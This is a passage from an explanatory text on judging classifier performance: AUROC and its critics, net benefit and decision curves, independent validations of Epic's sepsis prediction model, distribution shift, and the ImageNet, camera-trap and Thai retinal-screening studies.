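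The two ROC curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 16%. Model A has the higher true-positive rate below that point, and model B has it above, across most of the plot's width. AUROC includes the range where model B leads, even though operating there would mean more than 1,500 false stops per 10,000 inspections and, at these costs, the factory would do better using model A at a lower false-positive rate. If a miss cost 200 instead of 50, model B would cost less (2,980 against 4,396 for model A), so neither model is better in general.

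Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects ROC curves to cross often, because people mostly compare models that perform about equally well. He cites a 1998 comparison of several classifiers on ten data sets, in which no classifier led along the whole curve on nine of the ten.

### Hand's objection to AUROC

Crossing ROC curves were already a known problem, but Hand's main objection is that AUROC is an incoherent measure of misclassification loss even when the curves don't cross.

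Someone who does not yet know the cost ratio could find the lowest achievable cost for each plausible ratio and take a weighted average. Hand showed that AUROC amounts to an average of this kind, with weights that come from the model's own scores. Scale the two costs so that they add up to 1, and let $c$ be the cost of a false alarm. By the cost rule, $c$ is then also the right threshold. With the threshold at $c$, a model $f$ has an average cost of

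$$L_f(c) = c\,\frac{FP}{n} + (1-c)\,\frac{FN}{n},$$

and if the model is calibrated,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[L_f(S)\big]}{2\pi(1-\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate and $S$ is the score that this same model gives to a randomly chosen case. If many of a model's scores are near 30%, its AUROC gives a lot of weight to the possibility that a miss costs 2.3 false alarms. If another model's scores cluster around 2%, its AUROC gives more weight to a ratio of about 50. Yet the damage from a burst furnace is the same whichever model the factory buys. Hand compares this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on how tall each person is. His alternative, the H measure, applies one set of weights to every model, by default a bell-like curve that peaks where the two errors cost the same.

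In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) reply that the incoherence in AUROC comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. They consider this too optimistic because the best threshold on one data set may not be the best on the next. They draw the cost ratio at random, with all values of $c$ equally likely, and separately set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case. The expected cost then falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the weights on the cost ratios are the same for every model.

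They also object that Hand's default weights are no less arbitrary than equal weights, and *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) likewise calls his assumptions arbitrary. The factory shows how much this matters. Hand's original default puts less than 1% of its weight on thresholds below 5%, so it would nearly ignore the factory's costs. (A later version moves the peak to the base rate, which would suit the factory better.)

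The reply makes AUROC coherent, but only as the expected cost for a user who sets the threshold without looking at the costs, which no factory should do. Neither side disputes that AUROC is a sound measure of ranking. They disagree about which average to take when the costs are unknown. A factory that knows a miss costs as much as 50 false stops doesn't need an average, because it can work out the cost of each model at that ratio, as in the comparison of models A and B.

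### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers do this calculation with a measure called net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It counts the hits and subtracts the false alarms, after converting the false alarms into the same unit:

$$\text{NB} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $p$ is the threshold probability, the risk at which acting and not acting are equally good. By the cost rule, $p/(1-p)$ equals $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$. Never acting has a net benefit of zero. A detector is worth using only if it has a higher net benefit than both never acting and always acting.

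The factory's detector produced 90 hits and 495 false alarms in 10,000 inspections. At $p = 1/51$, each false alarm cancels a fiftieth of a hit, so the detector is worth 90 − 9.9 = 80.1 hits. It is useful even though 85% of its alarms are false. At $p = 0.2$, each false alarm cancels a quarter of a hit, so the detector is worth 90 − 123.75, or about −34 hits, and the factory would do better to switch it off.

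| A miss costs as much as | $p$ | Detector | Stop every machine | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 false stops | 0.05% | 89.8 | 95.1 | 0 |
| 50 false stops | 2% | 80.1 | −98 | 0 |
| 4 false stops | 20% | −33.8 | −2,375 | 0 |

*Net benefit multiplied by 10,000, in hits.*

Using the detector is better than never stopping a machine when $p$ is below 15.4%, its PPV, and better than stopping every machine when $p$ is above 0.11%, the share of unflagged machines that have faults. So the detector is worth using if a miss does as much harm as about 6 to 940 false stops. Whether a PPV is too low therefore depends on the threshold probability.

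These figures are for a detector that outputs only yes or no. If a model outputs probabilities, the user can move its threshold along with $p$. A decision curve plots the model's net benefit for every reasonable $p$, next to the lines for always and never acting. Apart from chance variation, only a badly calibrated model can fall below either line, and Van Calster and colleagues call a model harmful at any threshold where it does.

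ADNEX's net benefit was above both lines over the whole range of thresholds that clinicians considered reasonable, 5% to 40%. At 10% it was 0.44, and the other figures imply that giving all 894 women the extensive operation would have scored 0.43. Compared with that policy, ADNEX spared 296 women a needless operation and missed 20 malignant tumours. At a 10% threshold, nine needless operations count as much as one missed tumour, so avoiding 296 of them is equivalent to finding about 33 tumours, and the net gain is equivalent to finding 13. Despite its AUROC of 0.91, ADNEX was only a small improvement on operating on everyone, because nearly half the women had a malignant tumour and that policy was already fairly good.

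For the cancer-symptom models, the useful range depended on the symptom. The fatigue model beat both simple policies at thresholds from 7% to 42%, but the depression model did so only from 23% to 30%. A clinic that would offer preventive help to anyone with a 10% risk of worsening depression gains nothing from that model, and it could not find this out from the AUROC. Only three of the 29 delirium studies included a decision curve. (Even a good curve assumes that acting has the benefit written into $p$, which takes a trial to confirm.)

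### Who sets the costs?

People who know the work well can disagree widely about how serious each kind of error is. The clinicians' thresholds for ADNEX ranged from 5%, which means accepting 19 needless extensive operations per malignant tumour, to 40%, which means accepting one and a half. Hand notes that the costs of errors are hard to determine even in finance, where one might expect to look them up.

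If people disagree about the right threshold, evaluators can score models over only the disputed range. Flores and colleagues did this for tamoxifen, a drug that doctors offer to women at high risk of breast cancer. Different authorities put the threshold at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A threshold of 1.66% corresponds to treating 59 women who would not get cancer for each one who would, and a threshold of 3% corresponds to treating 32. They compared four models by averaging each one's loss over the range from 1.66% to 3%. In effect, they treated any prediction below the range as 1.66% and any above it as 3%, so errors that could not change a decision at any threshold in the range did not count.

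One model, tuned to a threshold of 2%, had the worst log loss of the four over all thresholds (0.193, against about 0.156 for the others). Within the disputed range of thresholds it had the best (0.0123, against 0.0153), so the doctors did not have to agree on a single threshold to prefer it. All four models ranked the women poorly, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.61, so even the best may not be worth using.

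Averaging over a range does not help when the harm from each kind of error actually differs from case to case. In prostate cancer screening, men may value survival equally but disagree about how much risk of erectile dysfunction they would accept for it. A single threshold imposes one answer on all of them, but if the doctor has a calibrated probability instead of a flag, each man can apply his own threshold. It also matters who chooses the threshold. The oncologists who capped the symptom alarms were protecting their own time, while the misses harm the patients.

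No one is there to judge each case when an automatic system acts, so somebody has to build the costs of different errors into it beforehand. In the factory, that could mean a threshold of 2% for most machines and a much higher one for the pump that cools the furnace. If a needless pump stop costs 3 and a missed pump fault costs 2, the system should stop the pump only when the risk of a fault exceeds 60%. The predicted risks then have to be accurate for pumps in particular. A calibration plot for all the machines together could look perfect even if the estimates for pumps were far off.

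## What did hospitals find when they tested a sepsis alarm in use?

About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague, so an automatic alarm is appealing. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic records software many American hospitals use, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Every 15 or 20 minutes the model uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital, the software alerts doctors or nurses.

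Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model at three sites, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Independent researchers then tested the model on their own patients.

### Version 1 in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis developed in 2,552 (7%) of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

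In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two AUROCs to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had counted every stay that a hospital billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. It had also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Epic therefore measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition of little use to a hospital.

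Epic objected that the Michigan team had used a low threshold, which would probably produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That could help explain the low PPV but not the low AUROC, and a higher threshold would have missed even more than 67% of the cases. Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. A higher threshold also delays the alarm. In another study of the model, described by the trade news site EHRIntelligence, clinicians acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher thresholds.

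In a stronger reply, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The model flagged these patients, who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find each one. That may be worthwhile if a check takes a nurse two minutes and she still takes the alarm seriously after 37 checks that brought no benefit.

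### How antibiotic orders gave the answer away

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as one of its predictors. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. At 2.15 the model's score jumps, because patients with such orders often had sepsis in the training data. By 4 p.m. the patient's organs have deteriorated enough to meet the formal definition of sepsis. An offline evaluation counts the 2.15 score as a correct prediction made almost two hours ahead, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and her own order raised the score. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

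Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's performance depended on such late scores. They calculated the results three times for 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, discarding more of the later scores each time. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign that a clinician had recognised the problem.

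| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed one of these orders before the patient met the definition. An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, so the model gave no useful warning when doctors could have learned something new from one.

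The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) announced the result with the suggestion that the model "may be cribbing doctors' suspicions". The evidence for that is real but weaker than the fall from 0.87 to 0.47 makes it look. The first part of the fall comes from discarding scores that the model produced after the patient already had sepsis. For the second part, Kamran and colleagues ran a comparison. They built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, with no access to doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they discarded the scores after the first order. Predicting sepsis earlier, from less data, is harder for any model. This could account for 0.09 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15, which leaves 0.06 for leakage. (The university's article also takes an AUROC of 0.87 to mean that the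 model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. At the hospital's threshold it flagged 79% of the patients with sepsis, and 84% of its flags were false.)

### The same alerts counted over six hours and over a whole stay

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Version 1 of the model raised an alert in 7,183 of them. The researchers first counted an alert as a hit only if sepsis began within the next six hours, the window Epic recommends, and then counted it as a hit if the patient had sepsis at any time during the stay.

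| An alert is a hit if the patient had sepsis | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within six hours after the alert | 550 | 6,633 | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| At any time during the stay | 2,253 | 4,930 | 41.5% | 31.4% |

The PPV is four times higher in the second row, although the alerts and patients are the same. About half of the 2,253 hits in that row came after sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was 0 minutes. The first row is therefore more relevant to a hospital that wants an early warning.

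Even that row flatters the model a little. The sensitivity of 14.7% is 550 out of 3,730 patients, but 5,433 patients had sepsis. The other 1,703 had an alert outside the window, and the table counts them as patients without sepsis. With all 5,433 in the denominator, the sensitivity is 10%. (The paper's analysis of timing puts 1,126 alerts in the six hours before onset, about twice as many as its table, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

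Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that went off at random. Its specificity was 95.5%, practically the same as the real model's 95.3%, because any alert that rarely goes off has a high specificity. They conclude that the model did only marginally better than the random alert. That seems too harsh, because the random alert had a sensitivity of 1.3% and a PPV of 0.4%.

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Patel, Crusco and colleagues combined the AUROCs from three studies of version 1 at 11 sites. The pooled value was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), well below Epic's range. They included only studies that reported an AUROC, which excluded the Houston study. The total of 922,754 patients overstates the breadth of the evidence, because two of the three studies are the Michigan ones already described.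 Those two cover overlapping periods at the same medical centre, so some patients are counted twice.

The third study covered nine hospitals, where the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A higher base rate does not lower AUROC by itself. The researchers think the model did worse because sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients, which would mean the model helps least in the hospitals with the most sepsis.

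### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had tuned the model before switching it on. For a fair comparison, the researchers chose the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each site.

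| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

*Results per encounter.*

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of OHSU's alarms were correct. Bayes' rule gives nearly the same PPVs from the other rows:

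$$\text{MetroHealth: } \frac{0.60 \times 0.018}{0.60 \times 0.018 + 0.04 \times 0.982} \approx 22\%, \qquad \text{OHSU: } \frac{0.60 \times 0.064}{0.60 \times 0.064 + 0.12 \times 0.936} \approx 25\%.$$

(The small differences from the table come from rounding.) An alarm at MetroHealth multiplied the odds that a patient had sepsis by 15, compared with 5 at OHSU. But sepsis was more than three times as common at OHSU, so PPV was still higher there. If MetroHealth had had OHSU's base rate with the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would have been about 51%. An administrator who compared the hospitals by PPV would conclude that the model worked better at OHSU, even though it separated patients with sepsis from the rest much better at MetroHealth.

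Michigan's alarm went off at a score of 14, while Emory could set its threshold at 37 and still catch 60% of its sepsis cases. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients.

PPVs of 13% to 26% are well below the target of about 60% suggested in earlier work that Kamran and colleagues cite. By the cost rule, though, an alarm with a PPV of 20% is worth having if a missed case does more than four times as much harm as a needless check, which is surely true for sepsis. The reason to aim for 60% must therefore be alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

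### The patients left out of the score

The sensitivity of 60% was calculated without some of the patients who had sepsis. In the first hour after arrival, version 2 gives unreliable scores to patients who don't yet have a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Epic recommends discarding those scores, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. The exclusion removed 9.8% of the sepsis encounters at Emory, 15.4% at OHSU, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% in Michigan.

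An alarm cannot catch these patients if the hospital follows Epic's advice, so a hospital planning its care should count them as misses. In Michigan the model caught 60% of the remaining 69.9% of sepsis cases, or 42% of all cases. The same calculation gives between 48% and 54% at the other three sites. Excluding these patients is reasonable for judging how good the scores are when the model can produce them. Michigan might also improve its results by drawing blood sooner, without changing the model.

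The researchers' definition of sepsis left out another group. It required a suspected infection, meaning that a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated count as patients without sepsis. An alarm could help these patients the most, yet flagging one of them would count as a false alarm. It is hard to tell whether this makes the model look better or worse, because nobody knows how many such patients there were or how many the model flagged.

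### Counting patients or counting predictions

In the table above, each hospital encounter counts as one case. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse receives alarms at particular moments. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Tufts Medical Center in Boston, evaluates version 2 both by encounter and by individual prediction, using the same 31,951 hospital stays. The hospitals were running a silent trial, so clinicians did not see the scores. Sepsis developed in 3.3% of the stays.

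An invented example shows why the two methods disagree. One patient develops sepsis at hour 16, and another goes home at hour 8 without it. For simplicity, the model calculates a score every three hours, and the alarm goes off when the score reaches 25.

| | Hour 3 | Hour 6 | Hour 9 | Hour 12 | Hour 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis at hour 16 | 5 | 30 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| No sepsis, home at hour 8 | 18 | 10 | – | – | – |

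Per-patient scoring keeps one score for each patient. For the patient with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues take the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which is 40. For the other patient, they take the highest score of the whole stay, which is 18. The patient with sepsis ranks higher, so the AUROC is 1, and the model has one hit and no false alarms.

Per-prediction scoring keeps all seven scores and labels each by whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. The scores at hours 9, 12 and 15 count as events. The other four count as non-events, including the 30 at hour 6, when sepsis was still ten hours away. The event has the higher score in 9 of the 12 possible pairs of an event and a non-event, so the AUROC falls to 0.75. There is now one hit, one false alarm and two misses, even though the patients and the scores have not changed.

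Now suppose the hospital mutes the alarm for eight hours each time it goes off, as many do to spare their staff repeated alarms. The false alarm at hour 6 is then the only one staff hear, because the system stays muted until hour 14 and the score of 40 comes at hour 12.

The real data showed the same pattern, although Tuttle and colleagues used a slightly more complicated per-prediction calculation. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They then averaged the hourly results.

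| Method of scoring | AUROC | PPV | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |
| Per prediction, alarm muted for eight hours | 0.53 | – | – |

They give several reasons why per-patient scoring flatters the model. To choose the score from the right eight hours, an evaluator has to know when sepsis began, which nobody knows at the bedside. Early false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis disappear from the count. And patients without sepsis mostly went home quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. (The researchers also left out 119 stays in which the first score came only at the onset of sepsis. If they all count as misses, the per-patient sensitivity falls from 62% to 56%.)

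Per-prediction scoring also distorts the result, because a patient who stays for a month contributes almost 3,000 scores and long stays dominate. It also counts every score above the threshold as a separate alarm, although a hospital may show only the first. The muted AUROC of 0.53 is calculated as if an early alarm were worthless, but a nurse who checked the patient at hour 6 might watch him more closely for the rest of the day and notice the deterioration at hour 12 without another alarm.

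The better method depends on what the hospital does with an alarm. If the first alarm puts a patient under closer observation until discharge, the per-patient PPV is a fair guide to the extra work. If every alarm calls a nurse to the bedside to check for impending sepsis, the per-prediction figures better reflect the nurse's experience.

### Why the per-prediction results differ between studies

Wong and colleagues also scored version 2 per prediction in their 2026 study. For sepsis beginning within four hours, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86, higher than the 0.62 at Tufts. The PPV was still only 2% to 4%, and staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one case.

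One difference is that the four health systems had tuned the model on their own patients, whereas Tufts used the general version. Tuttle and colleagues mention a study of a locally tuned model that had an AUROC of 0.84 per prediction with the same eight-hour horizon as theirs. But that model's per-patient AUROC was 0.89, only slightly higher than the 0.86 at Tufts. If the lack of tuning explained most of the gap, the per-patient score at Tufts would probably have been further below 0.89.

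The horizon explains little of the gap in AUROC. When Wong and colleagues extended the horizon from four hours to 12, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.02 at any site. The horizon affects PPV more, because a longer one allows more time for sepsis to develop after each alarm. At Emory the PPV rose from 4% at four hours to 5% at 12 hours and 14% over the whole stay, while the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and then 0.76. Someone could therefore make the model look better by reporting the AUROC for a short horizon and the PPV for a long one.

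That leaves the method of calculation as the most likely main cause. At Tufts, 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and high scores were also much more common at the start of a stay. Pooling predictions from all hours therefore raises the model's measured performance, because its scores tend to be higher early in a stay than on the third day. That pattern is correct on average but doesn't help a nurse choose between two patients who have just arrived. Tuttle and colleagues removed this effect by calculating performance separately for each hour, while the four-system study appears to have used pooled predictions. However, neither team tried both calculations on the same data, and their definitions of sepsis differed slightly, so this explanation is still a guess.

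### How much better is version 2?

At all four health systems, version 1 kept running silently after the switch to version 2, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. At 60% sensitivity, its PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1, so roughly half as many patients needed checking for each case found.

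Version 2 also depended much less on what the doctors had already done. When the researchers discarded all scores after the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model caught, its median lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites. This time, Epic's own reported AUROC, 0.83 to 0.86, was within the range that the independent researchers found.

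The comparison somewhat favours version 2, because clinicians saw only that version's alarms. An alarm could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later made the patient count as a sepsis case. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. The study also can't separate the benefit of the new design from that of local tuning, so a hospital that installs version 2 without tuning it should not expect the same results. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 still used version 1.

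Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, has scored even higher on AUROC. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it in community hospitals outside Duke and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960. The area under its precision-recall curve was much lower, between 0.177 and 0.252. Averaged over that curve, about three quarters or more of the model's alarms were false. The model still did far better than chance, since random alarms would have scored between 0.02 and 0.06 if sepsis was as common at these hospitals as at the four health systems that tested Epic's model.

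## Why does a score from one data set not carry over to another?

A test score estimates how well a model will perform on new cases from the same source as the test cases. Each hospital is a different source, and when nine hospitals ran the same first version of Epic's sepsis model, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. A difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. According to the National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), traditional learning methods assume that there is no such shift and break down when one occurs.

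### Three kinds of shift

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) sorts shifts by which probability changes: how often each kind of input $x$ occurs, $P(x)$; how often each label $y$ occurs, $P(y)$; or how likely a label is for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$.

| What changes | Usual name | Example in the factory | Correction without new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, $P(x)$ | Covariate shift | More machines run under heavy load | Reweighting |
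| Base rates, $P(y)$ | Label shift | Faults become rarer | Adjusting the predicted probabilities |
| The relation between them, $P(y \mid x)$ | Concept drift | New bearings vibrate the way old ones did before failing | None |

Suppose the factory's model is wrong about 2% of lightly loaded machines and 10% of heavily loaded ones. Light loads made up 80% of the test set, so the test error was 3.6%. A new factory has 80% heavy loads, so the error there is 8.4%, although the model is exactly as good as before at each load. Evaluators can predict the 8.4% from the old test set by giving each old example the weight

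$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

which is 0.25 for light loads and 4 for heavy ones. They need to know how heavily the new factory loads its machines, but not which of the machines have faults. (Nobody can tabulate images this way. A common trick is to train a second model to tell old images from new ones and turn its odds into weights.) Developers can also retrain the model with these weights.

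Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. In a test set of 1,000 inspections, the 200 heavy-load ones now carry 80% of the weight, so the estimate is about as noisy as one from 308 equally weighted inspections. Reweighting fails if the old data contain nothing like the new inputs. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) uses microscope images of tissue from five hospitals that stain their samples differently. Three of the hospitals share one type of scanner, and the other two each have their own. If no images from the three hospitals look like those from one of the other two, reweighting them cannot give a reliable estimate of a model's performance there.

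When only the base rate changes, faulty machines still look like faulty machines and sound ones like sound ones. The probability of a fault given the readings does change, but Bayes' rule gives the amount:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

A model trained in a factory where 1% of machines have faults might give a machine a 10% risk of having one. In a factory where only 0.1% have faults, the same readings would mean a risk of about 1.1%. If both factories stop machines whose risk is above 2%, a machine with these readings should be stopped in the first factory but not in the second.

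The new factory may not know its base rate, but it can work it out from the share of machines the detector flags, $q$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \frac{q-(1-Sp)}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

If the detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 9.25% of the machines, the base rate is 5%, provided that sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. A base rate of 1% with the same sensitivity and a specificity of about 91.6% would produce the same share of flags, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the flags alone.

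Concept drift has no such remedy. Two factories could have identical vibration readings even though a certain hum means a worn bearing in one and a new, harmless type of bearing in the other. Because their unlabelled data are the same, no calculation on those data can tell the factories apart, and someone has to open some of the machines to find out what the hum means.

Real shifts usually mix the three. Holzinger and Colletti trained networks to tell male from female students in 37,921 American high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. Changes in hairstyles and image quality altered the inputs, and a haircut that suggested one sex in 1950 might not have in 1975. Their best convolutional networks (a standard type of image model) correctly classified about 93% of held-out portraits from the training period, but only 79% of portraits from later years. The accuracy of a small, crude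 network fell from 69% to 62%.

They conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust. Its score does often drop the most, but 79% is still much better than 62%. The crude network catches up only on the most distant years, when every model does little better than guessing. Someone who retrains every few years should still pick the convolutional network, but expect it to score below 93%.

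### A copy of a test set that turned out harder

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and for years researchers ranked image models by their accuracy on its test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to make a second test set just like the original. They collected photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period. They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which photographs belonged to a given category, using instructions based on the original ones. They mixed old test images in with the new photographs to measure how often workers selected the old ones, then chose new ones with a similar selection frequency.

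The new test set had 10,000 images, enough to keep random error to about one percentage point, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, so it made over 60% more mistakes. The order of the models hardly changed. The model that had ranked first came third, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, ranked 64th on both tests. The old test was therefore useful for choosing a model, even though it was a poor guide to how often that model would be wrong.

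One suspect was the repeated use of the old test set, since developers had spent years tuning their models to it. If that were the cause, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more: each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with 1.1 points on the new one. (A loss of the same size for every model would not show up in this comparison, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.)

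Their explanation was that the new images were slightly harder. To see how much the choice of images mattered, they built another test set from the ten photographs in each category that workers selected most often. Average accuracy on it was 2 points higher than on the original test. All the images were correctly labeled and came from the same pool, yet changing the selection rule changed average accuracy by 14 points.

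The new images were harder than the old ones, even though workers had selected both about equally often. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of this discrepancy to a statistical flaw in the matching. Recht and colleagues had measured selection frequency with as few as ten workers per image. If half of all workers would select a photograph, there is about a 17% chance that at least seven out of ten will, which makes the photograph seem easier than it is. After correcting for this bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. The correction makes the models look less fragile than they did in 2019. Carrying a score from one data set to another is still risky, however, because a careful team trying to copy a data set made a harder one without noticing.

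### The same model at 546 cameras

Newer models have learned from far more data than those of 2019, but their accuracy still varies a lot from place to place. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested one such model, BioCLIP 2, on 546 camera traps (fixed cameras that photograph passing animals). BioCLIP 2 can recognise more than 800,000 species, but for each camera it only had to choose among those known to live there. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. An ecologist could learn little from the average over all the cameras about the model's accuracy at the camera in her own forest.

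She might try to fix a poor result by retraining the model on labelled photographs from her own camera. Jeon and colleagues tested this in the order she would have to follow. They divided each camera's photographs into periods of about a month, retrained the model on everything up to the end of one period and tested it on the next. Across the 20 cameras for which they give detailed results, the original model had an average accuracy of 75.8%, and ordinary retraining reduced it to 53.2%. The background changes with the seasons and the animals come and go, so a model trained on last month's photographs can do badly on next month's. A more careful method, which adjusts only a small part of the model and compensates for the imbalance between common and rare species, raised the average to 82.2%.

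Some of the drop to 53.2% probably comes from the design of the test. The training photographs show whichever animals walked past the camera, so a few common species dominate them. The test sets contain equal numbers of each species, so their base rates differ from those in training. A ranger who mainly counts the common species would probably see a smaller drop than one looking for a rare cat.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

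Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early, so Google developed a model to detect this damage in photographs of the back of the eye.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested the model in the laboratory on about 25,000 stored photographs from the national screening programme. For disease that needs a referral, the model had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the programme's human graders. All the photographs in the comparison were clear enough to grade.

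Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the system in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed them. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as ungradable. Nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms they could not darken enough. A patient whose photograph was rejected might have to travel to a specialist even if the nurse saw nothing wrong. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concluded that the technology "isn't working well in production yet".

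Two years later, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) reported much more encouraging results in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. The study covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, where the system produced its result while the patient was still there. For sight-threatening disease, its accuracy was 94.7%, with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The Thai retina specialists who checked every photograph had nearly the same specificity but a sensitivity of only 84.8%.

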